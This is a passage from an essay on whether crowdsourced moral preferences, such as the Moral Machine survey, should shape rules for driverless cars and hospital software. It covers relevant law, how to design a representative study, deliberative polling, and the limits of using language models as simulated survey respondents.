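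The German parliament followed the code's position on personal traits in 2021, when it amended the Road Traffic Act to allow driverless vehicles in approved areas. Section 1e requires such a vehicle to have an accident-avoidance system that gives human life the highest priority. If the vehicle can't avoid endangering one life or another, the system must not weigh those lives by personal characteristics. The section contains no explicit rule about sacrificing one person to save several, and Paulo and colleagues say the regulation of such dilemmas is still ambiguous.

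Bonnefon has criticised how Germany arrived at its code. In a passage that Paulo and colleagues quote, he accepts that a government may rely on well-informed specialists but regrets that citizens had no chance to voice their preferences, especially where the specialists disagreed. They disagreed, for example, about whether the number of lives saved should matter. The commission could have learned from a survey that people broadly support saving more lives, but a survey couldn't have settled whether doing so treats the victims as quantities to be traded.

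Bonnefon also chaired the group of experts that advised the European Commission on the ethics of driverless vehicles. Its 2020 report did not turn the Moral Machine's ranking into recommendations. The group thought it might be impossible to regulate exactly what a car does in an unavoidable crash. It proposed to accept the car's behaviour in a crash if that behaviour follows from how the car distributes risk all the time, and if the car distributes risk to make roads safer and protect different kinds of road users more equally. This is close to the approach that Krügel and Uhl tested with small risks in ordinary traffic, so studies like theirs are more relevant to European policy than studies of whom a car should kill.

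The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 doesn't rank potential victims either. It requires the government to consult on a statement of safety principles, lay it before Parliament and publish it. The principles must aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and for safer roads overall. In June 2025 the government opened a call for evidence on what the principles should contain, and it planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

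British courts would presumably not accept survey data, even from two million website visitors, as evidence that a manufacturer's car had behaved as a careful driver would. Judges in negligence cases compare a defendant's conduct with that of a reasonable person, whom they traditionally imagine as a passenger on the Clapham omnibus. In 2014 the Supreme Court held, in *Healthcare at Home v The Common Services Agency*, that evidence from actual passengers would be irrelevant, because the reasonable person is a legal standard for the court to apply.

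### From a survey to a rule, premise by premise

Survey findings about what people think do not by themselves show what a rule should require. *Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance* repeats the familiar philosophical point that a finding about people's intuitions supports a moral conclusion only together with some moral premise. Keeling (2017), in *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*, a commentary on an early study by Sütfeld and colleagues, objects to an argument that draws a moral conclusion from a claim about human judgments. As Keeling reconstructs it, Sütfeld and colleagues argued that because human moral judgments depend on context, there is good reason to program cars to match those judgments.

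An argument from survey to rule needs at least four premises:

1. The study measures a preference that the public holds.
2. The preference is a considered one.
3. Considered public preferences deserve weight in choosing the rule.
4. No right overrides the preference.

If all four premises are true, the preference counts in favour of the rule, although cost, safety or practicality could still outweigh it. Dewitt, Fischhoff and Sahlin (2019) reject this conclusion in the title of their paper, *'Moral machine' experiment is no basis for policymaking*. Other critics focus on particular premises.

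The study mostly does measure a public preference for saving more lives. It does not measure one about status, given how visitors responded to the slider, and whether it measures one about age depends on the question. The people who answered had also chosen to visit the website, so they may not represent the public.

**Is the preference considered?** In a 2020 paper that Paulo and colleagues examine in detail, the philosopher John Harris calls the answers "ill informed, unconsidered preferences, given instantly and thoughtlessly". He thinks a society's morality develops slowly and often painfully through history, art, literature and personal experience, and that an online game can't capture it.

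Some of the evidence supports Harris. Many people reverse their answers to hard dilemmas within a week, and few of them report thinking about the question in between. But a quick answer can still be thoughtful. Support for saving more lives persisted across most methods, including some that gave people other options.

Governments can't avoid the problem by asking philosophers instead. Paulo and colleagues cite research in which the order and wording of dilemmas also affected professional philosophers' judgments. Schwitzgebel and Cushman, who study this effect, have not yet found a level of expertise that reduces it.

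*Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* (Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane, 2021) argues that the Moral Machine's data can't directly inform policy but that policymakers shouldn't disregard it. It proposes refining the public's preferences first, using a method adapted from the philosopher John Rawls's idea of reflective equilibrium. Policymakers collect the public's judgments about many cases and compare them with several moral theories and principles. Where the judgments conflict with the theories or principles, policymakers revise one or the other until the whole is coherent.

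This works well for status. Visitors' choices in the game conflict with both the principle of equal treatment and the same visitors' answers on the slider, so there is strong reason to discard the choices. Age is harder because many people want a car to save the child but also believe that it should value all lives equally, and policymakers could reach a coherent view by giving up either the preference or the principle. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics*, a later account of the method, concedes that it is not yet clear how to decide which to modify. Until the method's supporters can explain how, two careful committees could start from the same survey and recommend opposite rules.

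Considered preferences might deserve weight because they are evidence of what is right, or because a democratic government should answer to its citizens. Critics have attacked both reasons.

LaCroix argues that a benchmark built on the Moral Machine measures how closely a machine's decisions match average human opinion, and that developers mistake this for a measure of how ethical the decisions are. Philosophers invented trolley problems to expose conflicts between intuitions and to prompt explanations of them, so the problems don't come with correct answers. Someone who doubts that objective moral facts exist could reply that agreement with society is the best available standard. LaCroix grants that the data would then be suitable, but answers that many researchers present their results as findings about ethics, not opinion. A car company could exploit the confusion by advertising a car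 as ethical because its decisions match survey results.

*Machine Ethics* gives the example of a government telling schools to teach children that being good means imitating the majority, which would outrage parents. Harris compares the Moral Machine to finding out whether the world is flat by asking people which answer they would prefer.

The comparison with the shape of the earth is unfair to anyone who gives public opinion some weight without treating it as decisive. Paulo and colleagues cite the political philosopher David Miller, who holds that a theory of justice should be tested partly against everyday beliefs about justice. Geologists don't test their theories against people's preferences about the shape of the earth. Majorities can be wrong about morality, as Harris says, but so can individual philosophers. Such mistakes don't show that either group's views are worthless.

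The democratic reason for giving preferences weight is also disputed. Schuster and Kilov argue that crowdsourcing and two other common ways of aligning AI with human values do not provide enough justification or political legitimacy when reasonable people disagree about a moral question. A notice from their research group, MINT, summarises the argument (*Paper in AI & Society (2025)*, 2025). The Moral Machine is an especially weak case of crowdsourcing because its visitors did not know that they might be deciding policy, many of the people affected never took part, and the website is not accountable to voters.

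Paulo and colleagues raise a problem that even a perfect referendum would not solve. If 70 percent of a population were elderly, a majority might vote for cars that spare the old at the expense of the young. Most people would see this as one group protecting itself, and would give the result less weight than a majority vote for saving more lives, which doesn't single out anyone in advance. Preferences about how many lives to save therefore have a better claim to influence the law than preferences about age, and they are also more stable across questions.

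**Does a right override the preference?** Harris also argues that the Moral Machine's researchers ignored the law, citing two English cases. In 1884 a court convicted two shipwrecked sailors of murder for killing and eating a cabin boy to stay alive. In a later case, judges allowed surgeons to separate conjoined twins, which would kill the weaker one, but only after a long legal process. Harris takes these cases to show that nobody may use a survey to settle in advance which innocent people a car will kill.

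Paulo and colleagues reply that legislatures can change the law, and that the public's preferences may properly influence what they do. It would be circular to condemn a preference merely because it conflicts with a law that people want to change. They add that the sailors acted in an emergency, whereas a government regulating cars can consider in advance a type of accident that is bound to recur. If a car could save only one of two groups and the law barred it from choosing, both might die just to keep the law free of blame. They suggest that a state's duty to protect life could even require it to let the car choose.

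That reply is persuasive against Harris's broadest claim, but its proponents accept that in a constitutional democracy, a majority can't pass a law that violates fundamental rights. Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights prohibits discrimination on grounds such as sex, property, birth or "other status" in the enjoyment of Convention rights, which include the right to life. A rule that favoured executives or women would almost certainly violate Article 14, even if a survey found that most people supported it.

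A preference for saving more lives is easier to defend as a basis for rules, but it can still conflict with constitutional law. In 2006 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that let the air force shoot down a hijacked passenger plane to protect people on the ground. The court held that the state may not treat innocent passengers as mere objects in a rescue operation. Programming a car to reduce the expected number of injuries, before anyone knows who will be hurt, differs from aiming a missile at known passengers. That may be why the ethics commission could prohibit offsetting victims against one another and still accept general programming to reduce injuries. The Moral Machine's dilemmas can't test this distinction because visitors always knew who would die.

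### The researchers' reply

The Moral Machine's researchers deny that they wanted to settle ethics by vote. Paulo and colleagues quote the researchers' position that policymakers should be, "if not responsive, at least cognizant" of moral preferences in different countries. Awad and colleagues discuss the German ban on age distinctions as an example. They accept that a government may decide against giving children special protection, but say it will then have to explain the decision and should expect a strong backlash when a self-driving car sacrifices a child.

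Most of the objections above do not apply to this reply, because a government can anticipate anger without believing that it is justified, considered or compatible with human rights. But the reply does not defend the voting system that three of the same researchers helped to design, or a benchmark that gives models better scores for sharing the public's biases.

A government that wants to use the Moral Machine to predict a public backlash needs evidence that it can, because the game did not measure how angry visitors would be. De Freitas and Cikara did measure outrage, and found that people were outraged by cars programmed to kill members of a particular group, whether old or young. A government that let cars favour children might therefore also face a backlash if one killed a pensioner by design. To find out whether this would be worse than the backlash if cars did not favour children, it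 would have to ask people about the programming as well as the death.

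## What would better evidence look like?

Suppose a hospital group uses software to decide which patients get a scarce treatment, such as a bed in intensive care. The software ranks patients by how much the treatment would probably help them. The group's ethics committee is considering an extra rule that the software should choose the younger of two patients who would benefit about equally. Existing experiments would not help the committee much. Most concern car crashes, and support for favouring the young in a crash ranges from 22 to 96 percent, depending on the question. The committee would do better to commission its own study.

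### A study of one rule

Before anyone collects data, the committee should publish which results would change its policy. It might promise to adopt the rule only if a majority supports it in every version of the question that allows equal treatment, with the whole 95 percent confidence interval above 50 percent, and only if a majority still supports it a month later. It might also promise to drop the rule if people over 65, who would lose beds under it, clearly oppose it. Otherwise the software would stay as it is. Lawyers would have to confirm beforehand that the rule is legal, because public support would not make it legal.

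The study needs a random sample of adults in the area that the hospitals serve. Address registers make this possible in some countries. For a citizens' assembly on AI in 2025, Switzerland's Federal Statistical Office gave the EPFL AI Center, part of a university in Lausanne, 7,000 randomly selected addresses. But most people ignore such invitations. Three American surveys in Voice of the People's *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* had response rates between 7.6 and 8.9 percent. At 8 percent, the committee would need to send 37,500 invitations to get 3,000 respondents, and those who reply might still have unusual opinions. It should therefore offer more money to a few hundred of the people who ignored the invitation, and check whether their answers differ from those of the first respondents.

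Weighting the answers to match the population also reduces precision. A simple random sample of 500 has a margin of error of 4.4 points, but Voice of the People gives 6.0 and 6.3 points for two surveys of that size. Each of those surveys is about as precise as a simple random sample of 250 people.

The committee can draw its scenarios from the hospitals' records, whereas most experimenters have no list of moral decisions to sample from. It can select 60 pairs of patients at random, change any identifying details, and show each respondent ten pairs. If support for the rule varies between cases with a standard deviation of 15 points, a study of one case has a standard error of at least 15 points. Using 60 cases reduces the part of the error due to variation between cases to about 2 points.

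The 3,000 respondents fall at random into four groups.

| People | Who chooses the patient | Answers on offer |
|---|---|---|
| 750 | Software | The younger patient or the older one |
| 750 | Software | The same two, "ignore age", or "I would rather not judge this" |
| 750 | Software | The same two, a random draw, or "I would rather not judge this" |
| 750 | A doctor | The same two, a random draw, or "I would rather not judge this" |

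Including the forced choice shows how much it inflates support for the rule. The groups with a random draw show whether people want software and doctors to follow different rules. Questions about the software should be about how the hospitals ought to set it up, because in the coal mine experiment people judged the engineers' choice differently from the robot's.

With these numbers, each group's margin of error is about 6 points, so the committee would need to see about 57 percent support. The margin for the difference between software and doctor is about 8 points in one country and 5 points in three countries combined.

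A month later, 1,000 of the respondents judge the same cases again. Asking for many sessions would be a mistake. In the kidney study by Keswani and colleagues, only 132 of the 1,410 participants completed all five sessions and passed the attention checks.

The table shows what the study would cost with two laboratories in each of three countries. The estimates are based on $40 per interview with a randomly selected person, $4 per interview with a volunteer from an online panel, and $60 per hour of staff time. Actual prices vary a great deal, so only the proportions matter.

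| Feature | Size | Cost | Error it reduces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result fixed in advance | One public document | A few meetings | Picking a favourable reading of the data |
| Random sample | 9,000 interviews | $360,000, against $36,000 for volunteers | Self-selection |
| Real cases | 60 | $36,000 | Results peculiar to one story |
| Several answer formats | 4,500 of the interviews | $180,000 of the $360,000 | Mistaking forced answers for policy preferences |
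| Human comparison | 2,250 of the interviews | $90,000 of the $360,000 | Mistaking views on rationing for views on machines |
| Repeat questioning | 3,000 more interviews | $120,000 | Treating passing answers as settled opinions |
| Six laboratories | Three countries | $100,000 for translation and coordination | Quirks of one team or place |

The total is a little over $600,000, compared with $1,600 for an experiment that shows one story to 400 volunteers. Random sampling accounts for more than half the cost. A team with a tenth of the money should give up random sampling before it gives up the real cases and the answer formats. Volunteers are good enough for comparing versions of a question, though not for estimating what share of the public supports the rule.

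### What several laboratories can fix

Psychologists have shown that large collaborative replications are feasible. Many Labs 2, published in 2018, repeated 28 findings with 15,305 people in 125 samples. About half of the findings replicated, and the median effect size (Cohen's d) fell from 0.60 in the original studies to 0.15 in the replications. Results depended more on the finding than on where teams tested it, so a failed replication could not easily be explained by one laboratory's carelessness.

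The teams must agree on exclusion rules beforehand, because some results of the 45-country trolley study depended on the rules used. But if a shared protocol contains a misleading question, all six laboratories will get the same misleading answer, and their agreement will look like confirmation. In the hospital study, each laboratory should write its own wording for a few of the cases, and the committee should trust a result more if it holds across the different wordings.

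### Real dilemmas instead of invented ones

In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) built the Moral Dilemma Dataset from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and ask whether they were in the wrong. It contains 1,618 dilemmas, such as refusing to pay for a brother's graduate degree, and 51,776 judgments, or about 32 per dilemma. The researchers started with 22,451 posts and had a language model retell each one without the forum's style. They then asked the model three times whether the result still resembled a forum post, and kept only the 7.2 percent that it never flagged.

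The hospital study's anonymised patient records need a check that Russo and colleagues used on their rewritten dilemmas. The researchers gave the original dilemmas to one group of people and the rewritten ones to another, and asked both about the main facts. The groups' answers agreed 86 to 92 percent of the time, so the rewriting had preserved most of what mattered.

The dataset shows that researchers can collect thousands of real dilemmas, along with the spread of opinion on each. It wouldn't answer the committee's question, because its dilemmas come from everyday life, the people who judged them chose to visit the forum, and the filter may have favoured unusual stories.

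### What people think after discussion

Some critics of the Moral Machine complained that visitors to the website answered without thinking. A deliberative poll is designed to address that complaint. Organisers survey a sample of people, give them balanced information, let them discuss it in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again.

The AI example with the most detailed results took place over a weekend in October 2023. Meta, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and a consultancy, the Behavioral Insights Team, asked 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to discuss proposals about chatbots. A control group of 1,108 people only answered the two surveys. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, calculated the effect of deliberation on each proposal's rating as

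$$\text{effect} = (\text{participants after} - \text{before}) - (\text{controls after} - \text{before})$$

The largest effect was in Brazil, where support for letting chatbots use past conversations without telling the user fell by 1.15 rating points more among people who deliberated than among controls. Across the four countries, 30 of roughly 150 comparisons were statistically significant, compared with the seven or eight expected by chance. Deliberation therefore changed some opinions but had no detectable effect on most.

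Some of these effects are hard to interpret. In Germany, support for letting people use chatbots in their relationships without telling the other person fell by about 0.1 points among participants and by 0.57 among the controls. Deliberation appears to have raised support by 0.45 points only because the controls' support fell further. In Brazil, participants had rated the proposal about past conversations 0.67 points lower than the controls before any discussion.

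Self-selection could explain such differences. The polling company YouGov interviewed 16,344 members of its volunteer panels. About a third were interested in taking part, and 39 percent of those invited turned up. Chang and colleagues say the results generalise to each country's population, but weighting by age, gender and education can't ensure that people who spend a weekend discussing chatbots think like those who don't.

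Later deliberations came closer to the hospital's problem. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 poll on Colorado's law about decision-making algorithms, with healthcare among the topics. The poll had 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. A month later, 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents, which act on a user's behalf. The lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants were wary of medical and financial uses but more open to them with safeguards, such as a user's approval before the final step. Conditional answers like these are useful to a designer, but a forced choice can't produce them.

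Citizens' juries and assemblies are smaller and write recommendations. In Ireland, 24 people met between September and December 2024 and made 25 recommendations on AI in healthcare (*Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector*, The Irish Times, 2025). The Swiss assembly's 40 randomly selected members produced 20 proposals, according to EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI*, which also describes a survey of 734 residents. A jury can suggest options and objections that a committee has missed, but it is far too small to measure public opinion. If 60 percent of 40 members backed the age rule, the margin of error would be 15 points even if the members had never influenced each other.

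Participants do influence each other, a common objection to deliberation. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) found that support voiced during discussion strongly predicted how a group's opinion shifted afterwards. The link was stronger when speakers justified their views well, but new arguments did not strengthen it. This is reassuring if participants were weighing the reasons, but less so if they were following confident speakers.

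Sponsorship is another worry. Meta chose the four countries for the 2023 event, and Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) lists Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal among the partners in the later event. A company can benefit from such an event by leaving awkward questions off the agenda, without distorting anyone's answers. In a paper announced by The Living Library, Malkin and Alnemr examine who commissioned projects of this kind and why.

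Opening the discussion to everyone would not solve these problems. California invited all its residents to give their views on AI in 2026, and Newsroom America's *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) lists the three themes with the strongest support, but as with the Moral Machine, the results describe only the people who chose to take part.

The hospital committee could add a deliberative stage in one country. If a third of its 3,000 respondents were interested, it could randomly invite 600 of them and keep the other 400 as controls. At the 2023 rates, about 230 would attend and about 300 controls would answer again. The committee should also survey invitees who don't attend and compare everyone invited with everyone in the control group, so that the result doesn't depend on who chose to attend. At $500 per participant, the event would cost about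 $115,000.

### Can language models stand in for the public?

A language model can answer a questionnaire in seconds, so some researchers propose describing a person or population to a model and using its answers instead of interviewing people.

*SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 45 models predicted people's answers in 20 datasets, including trolley problems from the Moral Machine project. A perfect prediction scores 100, and predicting an equal split across all options scores 0. For example, if 70 percent of people would divert a train and the rest would not, an equal split is wrong by 20 percentage points. A model that predicts 82 percent is wrong by 12 percentage points, so it scores 100 × (1 − 12/20) = 40.

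The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, averaged 40.8, and ten models scored below zero. Models did worse on moral dilemmas and risky choices than on ordinary opinion surveys. Training raw models to be helpful assistants improved their predictions where people agreed but worsened them where people were most divided. Hu and colleagues warn against relying on such simulations where errors could harm someone.

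All of those models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones are better. Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, tested sixteen, including Claude Fable 5.2, and expressed their accuracy as a number of real respondents:

$$r = \frac{V}{G}$$

A model is worth *r* respondents if it is as accurate, on average, as a random sample of *r* people. We calculate *r* as *V*/*G*, where *V* is the variance of one random person's answer and *G* is the model's average squared error. Claude Fable 5.2 did best, at 23 respondents on older surveys and 49 on polls published after its training. On a question that splits people 60 to 40, a model worth 23 respondents is typically off by about 10 percentage points.

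Combining a model with *n* real respondents in the best way is equivalent to surveying *n* + *r* people, where *r* is the number of respondents the model can replace. For a group of 750 in the hospital study, the model would add the equivalent of 23 to 49 people, which saves at most $2,000. Using more models hardly helps, because they make the same mistakes. All sixteen together were equivalent to 25 respondents on the older surveys. When the best model was wrong by more than five points, the second best erred in the same direction 93 percent of the time.

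On some questions, the errors were also larger than these averages suggest. A tenth of the questions accounted for half of the best model's squared error, and the committee could not know in advance whether its question was one of them. Bang and colleagues recommend human samples for single high-stakes questions.

Language models are particularly weak at predicting opinion on contested moral questions. On the Moral Dilemma Dataset, Russo and colleagues found that GPT models' estimates of the share of people who approved were off by about 34 points when opinion was most evenly divided. Always guessing 50 percent would have been off by no more than about 10 points. The models were also older, but the pattern matches Hu and colleagues' finding about divided opinion.

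Simulated experiments have a different problem, which is that they can show effects that people don't. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on 156 published studies. Models reproduced up to 81 percent of the main effects, but also showed significant effects in up to 83 percent of the cases where people had shown none. If one model had both rates, a significant simulated result would be about as likely without a human effect as with one, so it would not help a researcher judge whether the effect exists in people. Some of the missing human effects may be real ones that small samples failed to detect, but hardly enough to make the method reliable.

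Hoq and Weninger (2026) found in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* that models reproduced the direction of several human effects, but the size of those effects, and the conditions that strengthened or weakened them, varied from model to model. The claimed human–machine asymmetry in blame is this kind of result, in which one condition changes the size of another effect.

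### Why past agreement does not validate a new question

Suppose two models both predict the Moral Machine's result for age, in which people spared the young in 74.5 percent of choices. The first model predicts that people favour the young in general, while the second predicts that they favour the young when they must choose but often prefer equal treatment when it is an option. The Moral Machine's data can't distinguish the two models, because the game never offered equal treatment. If the committee's question included "ignore age" among the answers, the first model might still predict that about 75 percent would favour the young, and the second perhaps 30 percent. The committee would have to ask people that question to find out which model is right.

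A model may also have seen the old answers during training. Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 345 respondents on questions from the General Social Survey, a famous American survey, but only 13 to 79 on the other six survey programmes. Bang and colleagues suspect memorisation. A model that has memorised published results will pass tests based on them but may still fail on new questions.

Some researchers reviewed in *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) require testing a model against human data it has not seen. They also check the direction and size of effects separately, and examine whether the model's agreement with human data extends to new populations, times and settings. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) likewise distinguishes "survey-shaped output" from valid evidence. A model's fluent explanation of why a 60-year-old nurse would ignore age shows that the model can write such an explanation,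 but it is not evidence about nurses.

Hullman and colleagues prefer to correct a model's predictions with human answers:

$$\text{estimate} = \text{average prediction for all} + \text{average of (answer} - \text{prediction) among people asked}$$

For example, suppose a model predicts 70 percent support from descriptions of 10,000 people. Researchers interview a random 500 of them and find 55 percent support, where the model predicted 68 percent. They subtract the 13-point difference from 70 and estimate 57 percent support overall. This correction removes the model's bias if the 500 are a random sample. But the method saves few interviews unless the model predicts individuals' answers well. If the correlation between predictions and answers is 0.3, it saves at most about 9 percent of the interviews.

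Simulation is most useful in the hospital study before the fieldwork. The researchers could test draft questions on a model to find confusing wording or cases where one patient has an obvious advantage, then put the improved questions to people.

### How much evidence is enough?

The evidence a decision needs depends on how likely it is to be wrong, how much harm a mistake does, and how long the mistake lasts:

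$$\text{expected harm} = \text{chance of being wrong} \times \text{harm per week} \times \text{weeks until correction}$$

A company might correct a bad app setting in two weeks, while a legislature might take five years to repeal a bad law. If both mistakes did the same harm each week, the legislature would have to be 130 times less likely to make one for the expected harm to be equal. No survey can reduce the chance of error that much, so a binding rule also needs monitoring and an expiry date.

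| Decision | Evidence that would suffice |
|---|---|
| Whether a hospital app shows waiting times by default | A few hundred users, two versions assigned at random, a "no preference" answer and a record of complaints |
| Whether one hospital group's software breaks ties by age | The study above in that group's own area, with repeat questioning, legal review and a trial period with human oversight |
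| Whether a law makes every hospital break ties by age | The full study, a repeat by an independent team, deliberation with an agenda that no interested party controls, and a justification that respects patients' rights |

For the app, volunteers are good enough because the people who use it are the people it affects. Even a simulated survey would do for choosing which two versions to test.

The age rule needs more evidence, even though an engineer could delete it in a minute, because deleting it would not reverse any deaths that occurred under it. A company that decides how much evidence it needs by how easily it can change the code will ask for too little in the cases that matter most.

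Even a large and representative majority might not be enough to justify a law. Suppose 60 percent support the age rule when the alternative is a random draw, but only 35 percent when the alternative is to "ignore age". The rule would then fail the committee's published test. A legislature that wanted it anyway could not claim to be following public opinion, and would have to defend the rule on its merits to the older patients who would lose out.
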